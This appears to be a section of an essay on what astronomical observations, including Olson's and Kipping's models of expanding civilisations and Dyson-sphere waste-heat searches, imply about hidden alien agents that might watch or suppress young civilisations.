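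On these assumptions, life has already saturated about 88 per cent of the universe. Nearly everyone in the remaining 12 per cent could see it, so our empty sky is strong evidence against this scenario. Olson then raises the probes' speed to 94 per cent of light speed, extends the delay to 800 million years, and halves the rate at which civilisations appear. With these values, life saturates 98.8 per cent of the universe, but observers could see it from only 2.5 per cent of the part that remains untouched.

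Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, derives a simple formula for this effect. To see a civilisation without already being inside its territory, we need its light to have reached us but not its ships. If *v* is the speed of expansion as a fraction of light speed and *h* is the saturated share of the universe, the chance of seeing at least one expanding civilisation is

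1 − (1 − *h*)^(1/*v*³ − 1).

Olson suggests a rough upper limit of 63 per cent for *h*. At this level, humanity would be among the last 7 to 10 per cent of civilisations to arise under an untouched sky, which is unusual but not absurd. The table uses that limit.

| Speed of expansion | Average number of visible civilisations | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 7 | 0.09% |
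| 80% | 0.95 | 39% |
| 90% | 0.37 | 69% |
| 99% | 0.03 | 97% |

An empty sky is therefore good evidence against a universe full of slow, visible expanders, but almost no evidence against one full of very fast ones. The formula assumes that every expander becomes visible. Olson mentions in a footnote that some might avoid detection or leave resources unused for now, and an empty sky is no evidence against those, whatever their speed.

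If any galaxy-spanning civilisations are visible, the nearest is probably at a cosmological distance. Olson (2015) considers 81 scenarios in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, and this holds in nearly all the plausible ones. Astronomers would be more likely to find a cluster of altered galaxies than a single one, because a civilisation that can fill its own galaxy can probably reach others.

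Kipping (2026) extends the Hart-Tipler argument to other galaxies with a simpler model. Its only inputs are how often galaxies launch "infections", how fast these spread, and how early they can start. Rocky planets existed by 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce technology, so a cautious starting date is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. With that starting date and a speed of a tenth of light speed, infections would have reached half of all galaxies by today if only one galaxy in 240,000 had ever launched one.

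If infections could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies would be enough to infect half the universe. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, one per billion would be enough. Ten times as many launches would raise that share to 99.9 per cent, so a universe that is only partly infected requires a launch rate within a rather narrow range.

We can't conclude directly from this that infections are rarer than one per million galaxies. Kipping accepts that even if 99.9 per cent of the universe were infected, all observers would be in the remaining gaps. Under the self-sampling assumption, we can infer little about how many gaps there are from our presence in one.

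The self-indication assumption gives a different answer. Kipping supposes that whatever makes infections more common also makes observers more common. The number of observers is then proportional to *λ*e^(−*kλ*), where *λ* is the launch rate and *k* depends on the speed and the time available. A higher launch rate goes with more civilisations but leaves less room for them. The number of observers is highest when *kλ* equals 1, when infections have reached about 63 per cent of galaxies. Olson's upper limit comes from maximising an expression of the same form, so the match between the two figures isn't independent confirmation of either.

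Kipping even takes the lack of detected signals as some support for infections. If the self-indication assumption is right and nothing suppresses observers, the universe should be crowded, but it doesn't appear to be. Infections could be suppressing observers, though Kipping acknowledges that something else might be. The assumption may also be wrong.

An agent that lets young civilisations live at their own stars but stops them from spreading has not infected its galaxy in Kipping's sense, so the calculation would be the same even if such an agent owned the whole universe.

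### Searches for waste heat

Most of the energy an agent collects from a star eventually leaves as heat, whatever the agent does with it, and astronomers can detect that heat as infrared light. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) traces searches for this heat back to Freeman Dyson, who proposed in 1960 that a civilisation might collect all of a star's light. Such a structure is usually called a Dyson sphere, although Dyson had in mind a swarm of separate collectors, since a solid shell would be unstable.

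Dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, so it is hard to distinguish from Dyson spheres. The August 2026 instalment of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, by Olivia Curtis and colleagues, models the stars, gas, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies at 24 wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared. It tests whether adding Dyson spheres to the models explains the light better. To check the method, Curtis and colleagues made 1,419 test spectra, most of which included simulated Dyson swarms. In galaxies that have largely stopped forming stars, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight.

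None of the 129 galaxies showed signs of a swarm. Curtis and colleagues conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of their starlight. Earlier searches, which they review, covered more galaxies but were less sensitive or made more assumptions.

| Sample | What the search could rule out |
|---|---|
| About three million galaxies | Galaxies hidden completely behind very cold screens |
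| About 100,000 infrared sources | Capture of more than roughly 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's starlight |
| About 20,000 galaxies | Average capture above 1.7 to 2.9 per cent, after excluding the galaxies in which waste heat is hardest to recognise |
| 129 galaxies | Capture of a quarter of the starlight in more than 2.6 per cent of galaxies |

These results are evidence against agents that routinely consume whole nearby galaxies. They are much less informative about the rare, fast expanders in the cosmological models. A limit of 2.6 per cent of galaxies is 26,000 times Kipping's figure of one launch per million. Also, if an expanding domain covered the galaxies around us, it would probably cover the Milky Way too.

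These searches would miss an agent with only a thousand stars, because even if it captured all their light, that would be about one part in a hundred million of its galaxy's output. Finding it would require a search of individual stars. Project Hephaistos has made one of the largest such searches, covering about five million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light years. According to *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), the project found seven candidates, all small red stars with more infrared light than expected.

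At least two of them were false alarms. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined both with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that the extra infrared light came from distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars. Older telescopes had blurred each star and galaxy together. Background galaxies may also explain most of the other candidates, as suggested by radio signals near several of them and small offsets between the stars and the infrared light.

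Even if all seven turn out to be false alarms, the search covered only five million stars, about one in 20,000 of those in the Milky Way. Agents that hardly use their stars would produce no glow in any case. These include the quiet expansionists Vinding describes and agents saving their energy for a colder universe.

### A watcher or an empty sky

The evidence counts most strongly against the existence of agents that consume matter slowly and visibly, since we should see them whether or not they have noticed life on Earth. Expanders that travel at nearly the speed of light remain possible because few observers would see them before they arrived. Agents that destroy all life can't have sterilised our part of the universe often, but a few could exist far away.

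We know much less about agents that destroy technological life, because the relevant part of Earth's history is the century or so in which it has emitted radio signals, rather than the three billion years covered by fossils. The earliest signals have travelled about 100 light years, so weapons sent in response could have reached us by now only from within about 50 light years, even if they were launched immediately and travelled at the speed of light. A machine waiting in the Solar System could have attacked much sooner. That none has is weak evidence against the presence of one that attacks at the first sign of radio. A selection effect weakens this evidence further, because nobody would be discussing the question if such a machine had attacked.

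An agent that acts only when a civilisation starts to spread is consistent with everything astronomers have seen. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that such an agent is present and hidden, and a nine in ten chance that nobody is there. Both possibilities predict the same fossils, silence and absence of waste heat, so the surveys should leave that person's estimate at one in ten. This doesn't make the agent likely, since one could invent any number of hidden agents that fit the evidence equally well.

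Some future observations could distinguish between the two. An alien machine in the Solar System would show that something alien had reached it, though not necessarily what the machine was for. Seeing a civilisation spread freely through a nearby part of the galaxy would be evidence against a watcher with authority there. Launching self-replicating probes would be a more direct test, but it would be dangerous if the watcher existed. The five spacecraft that humans have sent on paths out of the Solar System don't test this, because none of them can copy itself.

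Telescopes are even less likely to reveal whether an agent reproduces. Olson expects expansion either from competition among many agents or from one dominant agent with a goal that needs resources, and uses the same equations for both. A collector around a star gives off the same heat whether the original agent controls it or independent descendants do. Variety in design would be an unreliable sign of descendants, because competition could lead them all to the same efficient design, and a single agent might build differently at different stars to suit its purposes.

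Counting observers provides more indirect evidence. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* argues that if large expanding civilisations exist, they should contain most individuals, so a typical observer should belong to one. Humans don't, which seems to count against expanders that fill space with descendants. It would count much less against a single agent that fills space with machines, because that agent adds only one observer. The fact that we live outside any such civilisation might therefore slightly favour expanders that do not reproduce over those that do.

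That inference depends heavily on what counts as an observer. If we count moments of experience instead of individuals, an immortal agent that thinks for a trillion years will have more such moments than everyone alive today combined. Its machines might also count as observers if they are capable enough to judge whether a young civilisation is dangerous.
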